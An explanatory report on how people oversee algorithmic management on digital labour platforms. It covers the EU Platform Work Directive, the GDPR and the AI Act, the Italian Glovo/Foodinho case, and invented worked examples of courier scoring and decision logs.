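# Human oversight of algorithmic management on digital labour platforms through dashboards and decision logs

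## How labour platforms manage work by software

Digital labour platforms let customers order paid work from individuals, such as car rides, meal deliveries or image labelling. Their software does much of what a manager does elsewhere. It assigns tasks, calculates pay, scores workers and can block their accounts. Human oversight means that people watch this software, judge its results and can change them. Dashboards and decision logs are supposed to make that possible. A dashboard is a screen that summarises decisions and their effects, sometimes with controls for intervening. A decision log is a time-stamped record of how the software reached each decision.

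The most exact definitions come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. It defines a digital labour platform as a service that meets four conditions. The service is provided at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as an app. It is provided at a customer's request. It involves, as a necessary and essential part, organising paid work by individuals, whether online or at a physical location. It uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The definition excludes services that mainly share assets or let private individuals resell goods.

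In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, chose a somewhat different scope. Its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) also covers services that only facilitate work, but it applies only where platforms use automated decision-making, so monitoring alone would not be enough. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, notes that the convention binds only the states that ratify it.

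The Directive defines automated monitoring systems as those that track or evaluate a person's work electronically, or help someone to do so. Automated decision-making systems "take or support" decisions that significantly affect the worker, including decisions on earnings, working time, account status and access to tasks. The word "support" makes this category much broader, so it includes a score that a manager consults before suspending someone, even though the manager makes the final choice. An automated decision in the narrower sense is one that software takes by itself.

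In practice, the line between software that recommends decisions and software that makes them is often unclear. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has warned about people who accept a recommendation mainly because a system produced it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process that works this way as automated in effect.

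Algorithmic management is the use of software for tasks that a manager would otherwise do. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) distinguishes two technical forms. Some systems follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as "if the worker is within a mile of the client, send the request". A programmer can usually trace why such a system produced a given result, though the worker often cannot. Other systems use machine learning, which derives patterns from past data, and even their developers may struggle to explain a particular result.

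### Rides, deliveries and data work

Ride-hailing was one of the first kinds of platform work that researchers studied. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review for the European Commission's research centre, cites American interviews in which drivers had 15 seconds to accept a trip. It also cites British fieldwork in which Uber drivers had to accept 80% of the trips the app allocated to them, and the app logged out drivers who did not accept one for ten minutes. American Uber drivers needed an average customer rating of about 4.6 out of 5 to keep their accounts. These studies date from roughly 2015 to 2020, so the figures may be out of date.

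Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, inspected Foodinho, the Italian company of the food delivery platform Glovo, in 2022 and 2023. Its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how the platform scored couriers. According to the company, its "excellence score" ran from 0 to 5 and covered the last 28 days of a courier's use of the platform. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work during busy hours 17% and missed shifts 5%. Recent days counted for more than older ones.

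The company also rescaled each component against all the couriers in the city. If the lowest value in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, the software stretched that range to 0 to 5. This made small differences between couriers large, and a courier's score could change because other couriers did better or worse.

The score affected couriers' income. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian professional news service, the authority found that a higher score gave couriers priority in booking shifts. Glovo seems to have moved away from this arrangement in Italy, since its *Privacy Statement for Riders* now describes a "free login" model in which couriers start a session when they like.

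Online data work looks different because there is no map and often no customer the worker can see. The Aapti Institute and the German development agency GIZ interviewed more than thirty-five experts on data work and content moderation. Some workers receive tasks in a queue and must finish one before they get the next, while software measures their speed and accuracy. One expert mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task. Another described a firm where people still assigned the tasks. Many of these workers work for outsourcing firms that combine ordinary commercial tools, so not all of the evidence concerns platforms in the legal sense.

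Platforms in the other sectors also use human staff. Wood found that the food delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers, who monitored couriers and orders in real time and resolved problems. He concluded that management by software alone was rare, but he had only qualitative case studies because no large representative studies existed yet.

### Four kinds of decision

The decisions that matter most to workers fall into four groups, which differ in how much time a person has to intervene and what that person can still correct.

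| Decision | Typical inputs | How fast it takes effect | Whether someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | Location, vehicle, distance, size of the order; in online work, skills and past results | Within seconds | Staff can move a task to someone else, but cannot return the time or the job that a worker lost |
| Pay | Number of tasks, distance, hours worked; sometimes current demand | When the offer appears, or when the platform calculates the payment | Yes, through a later payment, if someone notices the error |
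| Performance scoring | Tasks completed, missed shifts, customer ratings; in data work, speed and accuracy | At the next recalculation; the worker feels it when shifts or jobs next become available | Staff can correct the score, but other workers may already have taken the better shifts |
| Suspension or deactivation | Expired documents, undeposited cash, suspected fraud, low ratings | Suspension often at once; deactivation at once or after a notice period | Staff can reopen the account; lost earnings need separate compensation |

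Glovo says it assigns orders using the courier's vehicle and location, the distances, the estimated delivery time, and the order's volume and weight. It calls this algorithmic decision-making and tells couriers that they can ask for a human review. If an order went to another courier an hour ago, a review can explain what happened and may lead the platform to change a rule, but it cannot bring back the delivery. Pay errors are easier to correct because money paid late keeps most of its value, except perhaps for a worker who needed it that week.

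A low score can also have the same effect as a suspension while the account stays open. The online freelance platforms in Wood's review used software to direct work away from workers with poor ratings instead of deactivating them. Upwork, one of these platforms, warned freelancers that they might struggle to find new clients with a score below 75%. In such a case, no single moment would naturally lead the platform to send a file to a reviewer, the person there who examines automated decisions.

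Suspension (temporary loss of access) is far more common than deactivation (permanent loss), at least at Glovo in Italy. Garante Privacy records that a company analyst queried the platform for the inspectors and found 53,861 blocked accounts and 6,369 deactivated ones for 2022. The company counted only 36,545 couriers who had made at least one delivery since January of that year, so the figure for blocked accounts must include repeated blocks, accounts without any recent deliveries, or both.

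Many accounts were blocked for mundane reasons, such as an expired document or cash the courier had not yet deposited. The company said software sent the blocking notice and a person checked the documents before reopening the account.

A single case can mix human and automated steps in ways that are hard to see from outside. The Italian inquiry began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence during a delivery in October 2022. Foodinho told the authority that an employee had disabled his account by hand to stop others from using it. The menu of reasons had no entry for a death, so the reason was recorded as "other". The system then sent the dead courier a standard deactivation message, which the company called an error. With the blocking notices, by contrast, software acted first and a person became involved later.

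### Before, during and after

People can oversee a system at three stages. Before a decision takes effect, they can choose the rules and the data, or require someone to confirm a particular result. While the system runs, they can watch it and step in. Afterwards, they can review single decisions or look for patterns across many decisions. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential, because an operator may still be able to stop an output before it does harm.

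How closely people can oversee the software on a labour platform depends heavily on the decision. Nobody can check every trip offer within 15 seconds, so the important choices about assignment are made when the rules are set, and a dispatcher can only fix the occasional order that goes wrong. Before suspending a worker and cutting off their income, however, a platform can often wait an hour. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) supports this division of effort, recommending more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepting lighter forms where it is low.

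The same check can come before one decision and after another. Glovo's deactivation procedure, as the company described it to the Italian authority, began with an email about suspected misuse. The courier had six days to answer, and staff then read the answer and either reopened the account or ended the relationship. A courier who did not reply lost the account when the six days ran out. Staff therefore reviewed the courier's answer before deciding on deactivation, but the company had already suspended the account for those six days, which cost the courier money.

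### Who uses the screens

Operations staff see the most data. Glovo's "Live Map" showed them restaurants, couriers and the straight line between the two, with constantly updated positions. Clicking on a courier brought up a phone number and vehicle, and another click led to personal documents and past deliveries. Staff could also block or disable an account, and had to pick a reason from a menu. Garante Privacy lists eight internal teams with access to the map, including legal and finance, along with 82 agents at one outside call centre and 149 at another. Such wide access does not amount to oversight, because an agent who sees that a courier is stuck may not have the authority to change a score.

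Reviewers need to see the history of a single case and have the power to replace or reverse the result. At Glovo, the operations team judged couriers' replies, so the department that ran the service also heard objections to it.

Workers use an app that shows far less information. Glovo's couriers could see how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they had received, but could not connect a rating with an order or a customer. Customers can give ratings but usually don't know what effect they have. Workers' representatives mostly depend on documents that the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give them. Authorities can examine the system directly, as the Italian inspectors did when they had a head of operations log in and show it to them.

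The authority fined Foodinho €5 million. According to Eurofound's record of the case, the company's standard messages did not tell couriers that they could contest a block or deactivation.

### The case of the late courier

This example shows how these parts connect. The platform, courier and figures are invented, except for the score's weights, which come from Glovo's Florence formula, without the extra weight for recent days.

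On a Friday evening, a courier accepts an order and reaches the restaurant on time at 19:15. The kitchen is behind and hands over the food at 19:33, 18 minutes late. The ride takes the expected 12 minutes, so dinner arrives at 19:45 instead of the promised 19:27. Five minutes later, the customer gives one star out of five.

Before that evening the courier had 49 ratings with an average of 4.92. The new rating lowers the average to 4.84. Averages in this city run from 4 to 5, and the software stretches them to a scale from 0 to 5, so the courier's rating component drops from 4.59 to 4.20. Ratings make up a third of the score, so with the other components unchanged, the total falls from 4.08 to 3.95. This is below the platform's threshold of 4.00, and on Saturday morning the software flags the account for a reviewer to consider a suspension. Booking for the next shifts opens on Monday at 16:00,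 and couriers with the highest scores book first.

The earliest chance to prevent this came long before Friday, when somebody decided to count every rating in full. Excluding ratings for orders that the restaurant handed over late would have protected this courier and every other one who waits at that counter. The choice of measures in the score also matters. Wood reports that Foodora's formula in Germany contained no customer ratings, but gave 10% to a measure related to orders per hour, which a long wait could also have hurt.

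Foodora's app had couriers contact a dispatcher when they spent too long at a restaurant. A dispatcher could also have noticed that a courier was standing still there. The dispatcher could then have warned the customer that the kitchen was slow or recorded the cause of the delay, and either step might have changed what happened next.

After 19:50, the remedy is to remove the rating. A support agent can do that on Friday night if the courier complains and the platform can link the rating to the order. A courier who sees just totals, as at Glovo, can only object to their ratings in general.

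A reviewer who opens the flag on Saturday has two days to correct the score without anyone losing out. This reviewer has the best chance of getting the case right, provided that the screen shows the arrival at 19:15 and the handover at 19:33. If it shows only the score and the single star, the courier's service seems to have got worse. A reviewer who opens the flag on Tuesday can still decide against a suspension and restore the score to 4.08, but by then other couriers will have booked the Friday and Saturday evenings.

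## What the law requires of platforms

Articles 10 and 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive protect the courier whose score fell after one late dinner, at least in countries that have put the directive into national law. A person must make the decision on suspension. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, name someone to talk to, and answer a request for review within two weeks. Article 9 covers what the platform should have told the courier about the scoring system beforehand. The three articles protect many self-employed workers as well as employees, but Article 11 excludes some of the self-employed.

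### What workers must know in advance

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing which automated systems they use and what kinds of decision those systems take or support. For a decision-making system, the platform must also give the main parameters and their relative importance, explain how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result, and state the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. In the courier's case, the platform should disclose how customer ratings affect the score and that a low score can lead to suspension.

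The Directive does not define "main parameters". The Spanish trade union CCOO takes the term to include the variables, their weights and the rules for using them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's guide *Interpreting the Platform Work Directive* (2026). A platform might prefer to say that ratings matter more than missed shifts, without giving percentages. That would arguably satisfy the words "relative importance", but a courier could not use it to work out how much one bad rating counts against them.

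A platform must give workers concise information about its algorithmic management systems by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Workers can also request detailed information. Their representatives must receive the detailed information before the platform starts using a system, and authorities must receive it on request.

All of this describes the system in general, so the courier would not learn from it that Friday's single star caused the drop. Another part of Article 9 may help more, because it lets workers obtain the personal data their work generated, including ratings and reviews, and move it to another platform. The platform must still protect the customer's data, which could limit how much a courier learns about who gave which rating.

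### People with the power to override

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee how individual decisions affect workers and to evaluate those effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The platform must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or punish them for doing it. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to change the system or stop using it.

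ETUC reports that the European Commission's expert group understands Article 10 as "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people monitor the system and intervene where necessary, without approving every decision. This seems to be the only workable reading for trip offers.

Article 10(5) sets a stricter rule for account decisions. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and any other decision of equivalent detriment. The paragraph contains no exception for expired documents or suspected fraud. Foodinho, whose software blocked accounts before staff became involved, would have to have a person make the decision before an account is blocked.

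That could mean a lot of work. If each of its 53,861 blocked accounts for 2022 had been blocked separately, staff would have had to make about 148 blocking decisions a day.

Article 10(5) also does not specify how closely the person must look at a case. The requirements of competence, training and authority apply to the people in charge of oversight and evaluation, and do not clearly extend to whoever signs a suspension. A platform could try to comply by having one employee quickly confirm all of the day's suspensions. A court might well reject that, but the Directive sets no minimum review time and does not list the evidence the person must consider.

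The word "restrict" could have a broad meaning. Recital 46, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Directive's articles, describes restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including access to assignments. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. If "restrict" is read this way, a score that shuts couriers out of shift booking altogether would need a human decision. A score that only makes them book later is less clearly a restriction, because any ranking makes some couriers book after others.

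### Reasons, review and a deadline that can expire early

Article 11 entitles workers to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. Under Recital 49, this includes "the lack of a decision", so a freelancer who stops receiving offers could ask why. The platform must also name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts.

Platforms must give workers written reasons for decisions with serious consequences, including suspension, termination and refusal to pay for completed work. The worker must receive these reasons no later than the date the decision takes effect. This deadline is useful for a termination with a notice period but gives no warning of an immediate suspension.

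Workers can then ask the platform to review the decision, directly or, where national law allows, through a representative. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision violated the worker's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it without delay and within two weeks of adopting it.

The two periods match only if the worker complains at once. Suppose a reviewer suspends the courier on day 0 and the suspension violates the courier's rights:

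| Courier asks for a review | Platform must reply by | Platform must correct the decision by |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Day 5 | Day 19 | Day 14 |
| Day 20 | Day 34 | Day 14 |

A courier who waits five days to request a review could receive a timely reply after the deadline for correction has passed. A courier who waits 20 days makes the request six days after that deadline. The Directive sets no time limit for requesting a review, and late requests are likely where the effect is gradual, because someone may need several weeks to notice that good shifts have become rare.

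If a platform has not corrected a decision by day 14, the more plausible reading is that it has missed its deadline and must still correct the decision. The platform might argue that correction is then "not possible" and that it owes only the compensation Article 11(3) provides for in that case. This argument is weak when the decision is a suspension, because staff can reopen an account on day 20 as easily as on day 10. The standard in Recital 49 is correction "without undue delay", with no mention of a period that starts with the decision.

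The early deadline makes more sense if platforms are supposed to look for their own mistakes. Article 11(3) does not require a complaint before correction, so a reviewer who discovers the restaurant's delay on Sunday has to act even if the courier has not complained. Article 26 allows national lawmakers to adopt more favourable rules, so they could add a second period, running from the request, for workers who complain late.

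Article 11 does not require a platform to reopen a courier's account while it reviews a suspension, so a wrongly suspended courier could lose two weeks of income even if the platform meets every deadline. It also does not require a second reviewer who took no part in the original decision.

ETUC wants an independent body to settle disputes that remain after the review. It gives the example of a worker wrongly suspended for three days, for whom going to court might cost more than the lost pay. Article 18 requires member states to provide access to timely and impartial dispute resolution, but lets them decide how.

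Data protection authorities can impose fines for violations of Articles 7 to 11, up to the EU data protection law maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The self-employed workers outside Article 11

Article 11(5) excludes people who are also "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on fairness between online platforms and businesses. Under that regulation, an individual is a business user if they offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in a commercial or professional capacity. A self-employed cleaner who finds private households through an app would probably be excluded, but a freelancer who translates only for companies would not, because companies are not consumers.

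Delivery and ride-hailing are harder to classify. If the courier sells a delivery to the customer and the platform only connects them, the courier looks like a business user. If the platform sells the delivery and pays the courier to make it, the exclusion should not apply. Platforms that describe themselves as intermediaries therefore have a reason to argue that the courier is the seller, although a courier whom a court recognises as an employee would have a strong counterargument.

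Article 11, including the contact person and the two-week reply, does not apply to business users. The 2019 regulation instead requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends them, generally to give 30 days' notice of termination, and to run an internal complaints procedure unless it is a small company. The regulation does not set a two-week limit for answering complaints. Articles 9 and 10 still apply to these workers, so a person must decide whether to suspend them.

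The substitute rules may change, because EU governments want to repeal parts of the 2019 regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. If lawmakers removed the complaints procedure without changing Article 11(5), some self-employed workers could have neither that procedure nor the right to human review under Article 11.

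Self-employed workers also have weaker collective rights. Under Article 15, their representatives can receive information about the systems and the results of the evaluation, but only to protect personal data. They have no right to take part in the evaluation.

### Decisions that software takes and decisions it supports

Before the Directive, platform workers mainly relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

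The Directive is wider than Article 22 because it covers decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems. If software flags a late courier and a reviewer studies the case before suspending the account, Article 22 does not apply because the decision is not solely automated. The software still supported the decision, so the courier can demand reasons and a review under the Directive.

Under Article 22, a platform can defend itself by showing that an employee was involved. The dispute is then about what the employee actually did, as in the Dutch cases about Uber's driver suspensions. A worker who relies on Article 11 of the Directive does not have to win that dispute first.

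Article 10(5) is also stricter than Article 22 on suspensions, because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. On assignment and pay, Article 22 can be stricter, because it prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless one of its exceptions applies, while the Directive lets software make these decisions and gives workers an explanation and a review afterwards. A single trip offer may not have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but a pattern of withheld offers could.

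The European Commission has proposed a rewrite of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation by building its business model around it. Her concern applies quite directly to labour platforms, which could say that instant assignment is the service they sell.

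The proposal has not become law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by August, and Barczentewicz expected negotiations to continue into 2027 (*Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*).

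Article 10(5) of the Directive is a separate rule, so it would still prohibit automated suspensions if the rewrite passes. The rewrite would matter more for assignment and pay, and for workers in countries that have not yet adopted the Directive's rules.

### Logs under the AI Act

The Directive does not expressly require platforms to keep a decision log, but they will find it hard to comply without one. For example, a platform cannot write a substantiated reply about Friday's score if it kept only Saturday's total. Article 21 allows courts and authorities to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence that it controls, but the platform cannot disclose data it never stored.

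The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets explicit logging duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems used to recruit workers, decide the terms or termination of a working relationship, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitor and evaluate performance or behaviour. The Act refers to "work-related" relationships and its recitals mention people who work through platforms, so a courier does not need to be an employee to be covered.

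Annex III covers only some task allocation. It would cover software that favours couriers who rarely refuse orders, because that software uses their behaviour. Software that sends an order to the nearest courier probably falls outside it, because location is hardly a personal trait.

The system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Eurofound's example of a rule that sends requests to workers within a mile would fall outside the Act. Glovo's Florence score might too, if people chose the weights and the software only calculated the score. The Directive applies to both because it covers automated systems whatever technique they use.

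Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article does not list the fields that a log of work decisions must contain. A platform might comply by recording that the software recalculated a score at 19:50, even if the entry leaves out the handover time that would clear the courier.

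Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A platform that builds its own software is both. Because the Directive's evaluation cycle is two years, a platform could have deleted the first year and a half of logs by the time the evaluation begins, unless another law requires longer storage.

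Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software suggests. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

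The National Law Review, a legal news service, notes that the AI Act's rule on oversight staff is similar to the Directive's. The AI Act also sets requirements for the software. Under Article 14, the developer is partly responsible if a platform's reviewer has full authority to restore a courier's score but the screen offers no way to do it.

These AI Act duties do not yet apply to work systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Society for Computers & Law reports that lawmakers adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026, separately from the GDPR proposal, which belongs to the same simplification effort. For a year, then, platforms must answer requests for review under the Directive while the AI Act does not yet require logs to support their answers. The gap may last longer for older software, because the Act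 generally covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly.

### Which countries met the deadline

A directive obliges governments to pass laws. Until a government does, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive in court against a private company, so the rights in Articles 9 to 11 depend on where the worker lives.

In late November 2026, the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the Directive's rules. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report of 4 December, lists Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania as the only countries that met the deadline, citing the news site EUobserver.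 It adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, while about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

Such counts depend on how adoption is defined. On 27 October, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) found that no country had fully adopted the rules. Some of the four countries may have acted in the five weeks since, or the lawyers may have applied a stricter test. A law passed on time can also copy Article 11(3) word for word and leave the problem with that article's own deadline unsolved.

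Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the Directive to reduce protection in other areas of labour law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Article 26 of the Directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for lowering the protection platform workers already have.

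The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline for adopting a directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. These proceedings take time, and a fine does not restore a suspended worker's account. Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, therefore remains an important protection against automated suspensions in most of the EU.

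### Rules outside the EU

The ILO's new convention on platform work, No. 193, could extend similar protections to countries outside Europe that ratify it. ILO delegates negotiating the draft in 2025 defined platform workers regardless of employment status, so the draft included the self-employed.

Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers app workers whom companies treat as independent contractors. It defines "deactivation" broadly to include blocks and other material restrictions on access to the app. Companies generally have to give 14 days' notice, have a person review the decision and provide the records behind it, though they can act faster in cases of egregious misconduct. The notice period is an advantage over the Directive because workers can challenge a decision while still earning money.

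In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing by AI alone. Its value for platform workers depends on whether it protects independent contractors and treats the loss of an account as firing. In 2020, California voters approved a measure that lets ride-hailing and delivery companies treat their drivers as contractors, so a rule limited to employees would not cover most of them.

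## What a decision log records

Much of the information used to produce an assignment or a score changes within seconds. A platform that does not save it at the time may be unable to recover it later, when a worker asks for an explanation or a review.

### From the app to the archive

The record begins with events on people's phones, such as a courier's app sending a location, a restaurant marking an order as ready, or a customer leaving a star rating. The software combines these events with stored data, such as the courier's past acceptance rate, to make a decision. The platform can later add the outcome, such as whether the courier accepted and when the food arrived.

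*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes how DoorDash, an American delivery platform, chose which courier to offer each order. The software first listed couriers who were nearby or about to finish another delivery. Machine-learning models then predicted when the food would be ready, how long the trip would take and how likely each courier was to accept. An optimisation program used these predictions to score the possible offers and chose one, or waited if a better courier might soon be free. The predictions and scores all affect who gets the work, but a log that records only the final offer omits them.

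*ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers and passengers every two seconds, and that one small city produced 44.3 million dispatch records in 38 days, or about 1.2 million a day. Staff need a good way to search that many records. They can easily find the driver who got a trip by looking up the trip, but a driver who was considered and not chosen appears only in the list of candidates. If staff can search only by the chosen driver, they will not find the decisions that the other driver wants to challenge.

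To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs roughly these fields:

| Field | What the platform should store |
|---|---|
| Time and case | The exact time, the order or account number, and the run of the software that produced the decision |
| Inputs | The values the software used, where each came from and how old it was |
| Version | The model, rules and settings in force at that moment |
| Options | Every worker or action the software considered, and any it ruled out beforehand |
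| Scores | The score of each option, broken down into its parts |
| Threshold | Any limit that triggered a penalty or a flag |
| Result | What the software decided or recommended, and when it took effect |
| Human action | Who examined the case, what they saw, what they changed and why |
| Later correction | The new result, with the original left in place |

The version recorded in the log has to include the settings because staff can change them without changing the model. At DoorDash, teams tune configurations for each type of business, as Gupta and Arwood (2024) explain in *Meeting DoorDash Growth with a Self-Service Logistics Configuration Platform*.

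Some settings now change automatically. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes software that adjusts DoorDash's dispatch program about three times a minute. For each store, the software picks one of five multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2. A high multiplier favours fast delivery, while a low one favours giving several orders to one courier. The same couriers and orders could therefore lead to different assignments 20 seconds apart, and nobody could explain the difference from a log that omits the multiplier.

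Each entry in DoorDash's training data records the conditions at the store, the multiplier, the conditions in the next run and a later measure of delivery times. Wu and colleagues estimate that using the system everywhere would produce 172.8 million entries a day. The entries are meant for training the software, and the measure of delivery times is an average for a whole region, so nobody could use them to explain why a particular courier missed an order. DoorDash may well keep other records for that purpose.

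### Three couriers and a penalty

In this invented example, a platform needs a courier for an order at 18:42. The software adds four minutes to the total for any courier who accepted fewer than 80% of recent offers, then chooses the courier with the lowest total.

| | Courier A | Courier B | Courier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes from the restaurant | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Age of the location data | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
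| Acceptance rate | 76% | 91% | 88% |
| Penalty in minutes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | **11** | 14 |
| Total without the penalty | **9** | 11 | 14 |

A log that recorded only the result would show that the platform offered the order to courier B at 18:42. Even if the entry also showed that B was 11 minutes away, it would look unremarkable, and nobody could tell from it that a closer courier lost the order because of a penalty.

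The full log lets a reviewer remove the penalty and rerun the calculation. Courier A then wins with 9, so A lost the offer only because of the penalty. The reviewer can also work out that any penalty above two minutes would have had the same effect, which matters if the platform is considering halving it. At exactly two minutes, A and B would tie, and the log would need to include the tie-breaking rule.

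The penalty may be unfair. Courier A may have refused several orders from a restaurant with long waits, which the people who set the 80% threshold may not have considered. They are unlikely to learn of the problem if the log records only the winning courier.

### What a replay can establish

A reviewer should first replay the decision unchanged. The reviewer can't put much trust in a changed replay unless the unchanged one gives the original result. If the stored inputs and versions do not produce courier B again, either the log is incomplete or the software makes some random choices. DoorDash's *4 essential steps for building a simulator* notes that more deterministic systems are generally easier to simulate.

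Real dispatch systems also match many orders at once. DiDi's software gives every possible pair of driver and trip a weight, then looks for the set of pairs with the highest total weight. If courier A had received a different order in the same run, removing the penalty might move A to the 18:42 order and leave A's original order for another courier. The reviewer would need the data for the whole run to see this.

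A replay becomes less reliable for anything that happens after the changed decision. *Gaining Insights in a Simulated Marketplace with Machine Learning at Uber* (Chen and Wang, 2019) describes the problem. When the simulator matched a driver with a different rider, it could no longer reuse the driver's recorded movements, because the driver would have gone somewhere else. Uber's engineers built a model of driver movements to reproduce how drivers spread across a city, rather than to predict each driver's movements perfectly. This is good enough for comparing two matching rules, but it cannot establish what courier A would have earned that evening.

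The platform could still replay each run of the past month separately and count the offers that A lost to the penalty. The count would probably overstate the damage, because A might have declined some of those offers, and if three came within ten minutes, A could perhaps have delivered only one.

Monetary estimates deserve even more caution. In DiDi's simulations, a new way of profiling drivers and passengers raised the total value of trips by up to 4.35%. In a 14-day live trial in one city, the increase was 0.47%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger is the best result from simulations of several cities, but the gap is wide enough that a platform should not calculate a courier's compensation from a simulation alone.

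### The late courier's log

The case of the courier whose score fell after one late dinner delivery would produce a longer record. The entries below continue that invented example and assume that the platform stores quite a lot of data.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Friday 19:15 | Courier arrives at the restaurant, according to the phone's location |
| **Friday 19:33** | **Missing: the restaurant hands over the food 18 minutes late** |
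| Friday 19:45 | Courier delivers the order; promised time 19:27 |
| Friday 19:50 | Customer gives one star, without a reason |
| Friday 19:50 | Software recalculates the score: average rating from 4.92 to 4.84, total from 4.08 to 3.95 |
| Saturday 08:00 | Total is below the threshold of 4.00; software flags the account for possible suspension |
| Saturday 09:10 | Reviewer opens the case |

Every entry is accurate and the software's arithmetic is correct. A careful reviewer might notice that 30 minutes passed between arrival and delivery, although the ride should take 12. The courier could have spent the other 18 minutes waiting at the counter or taking a break, but the log doesn't show which.

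Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. On a delivery platform, the courier would then be blamed.

Platforms can measure the missing waiting time. DoorDash tracks how long couriers wait at restaurants, and its dispatch software uses the median wait at each store as an input. In the trial that Wu and colleagues report, the average wait under the old settings was 277 seconds, or about four and a half minutes. A platform with such data could attach the waiting time to the order and show it to the reviewer. But if the dispatch team keeps the waiting times and another team calculates the scores, the platform may never combine the two.

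### Reviewability and decision provenance

Cobbe and her co-authors call a decision process reviewable if its records allow someone to assess all of it, including the human parts. They take the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. The official must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. The researchers do not want to impose these legal standards on companies, but they think the same approach works for automated decisions in any sector. Under this approach, leaving out the restaurant's delay is a defect even though the score is arithmetically correct.

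The paper's framework has four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. Applied to the late courier's case, it covers records from long before Friday. Someone decided to count every rating in full, and there may be minutes of the meeting where this was decided. Someone may also have tested how much one bad rating could change a score. Engineers often do not save such records because it does not occur to them that anyone will need them, a problem the paper calls "unwitting opacity".

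*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes a related kind of record, which shows where each piece of data came from, which systems handled it and what it went on to affect. The paper gives the example of a faulty sensor whose reading causes errors in other systems, where nobody can easily see the connection.

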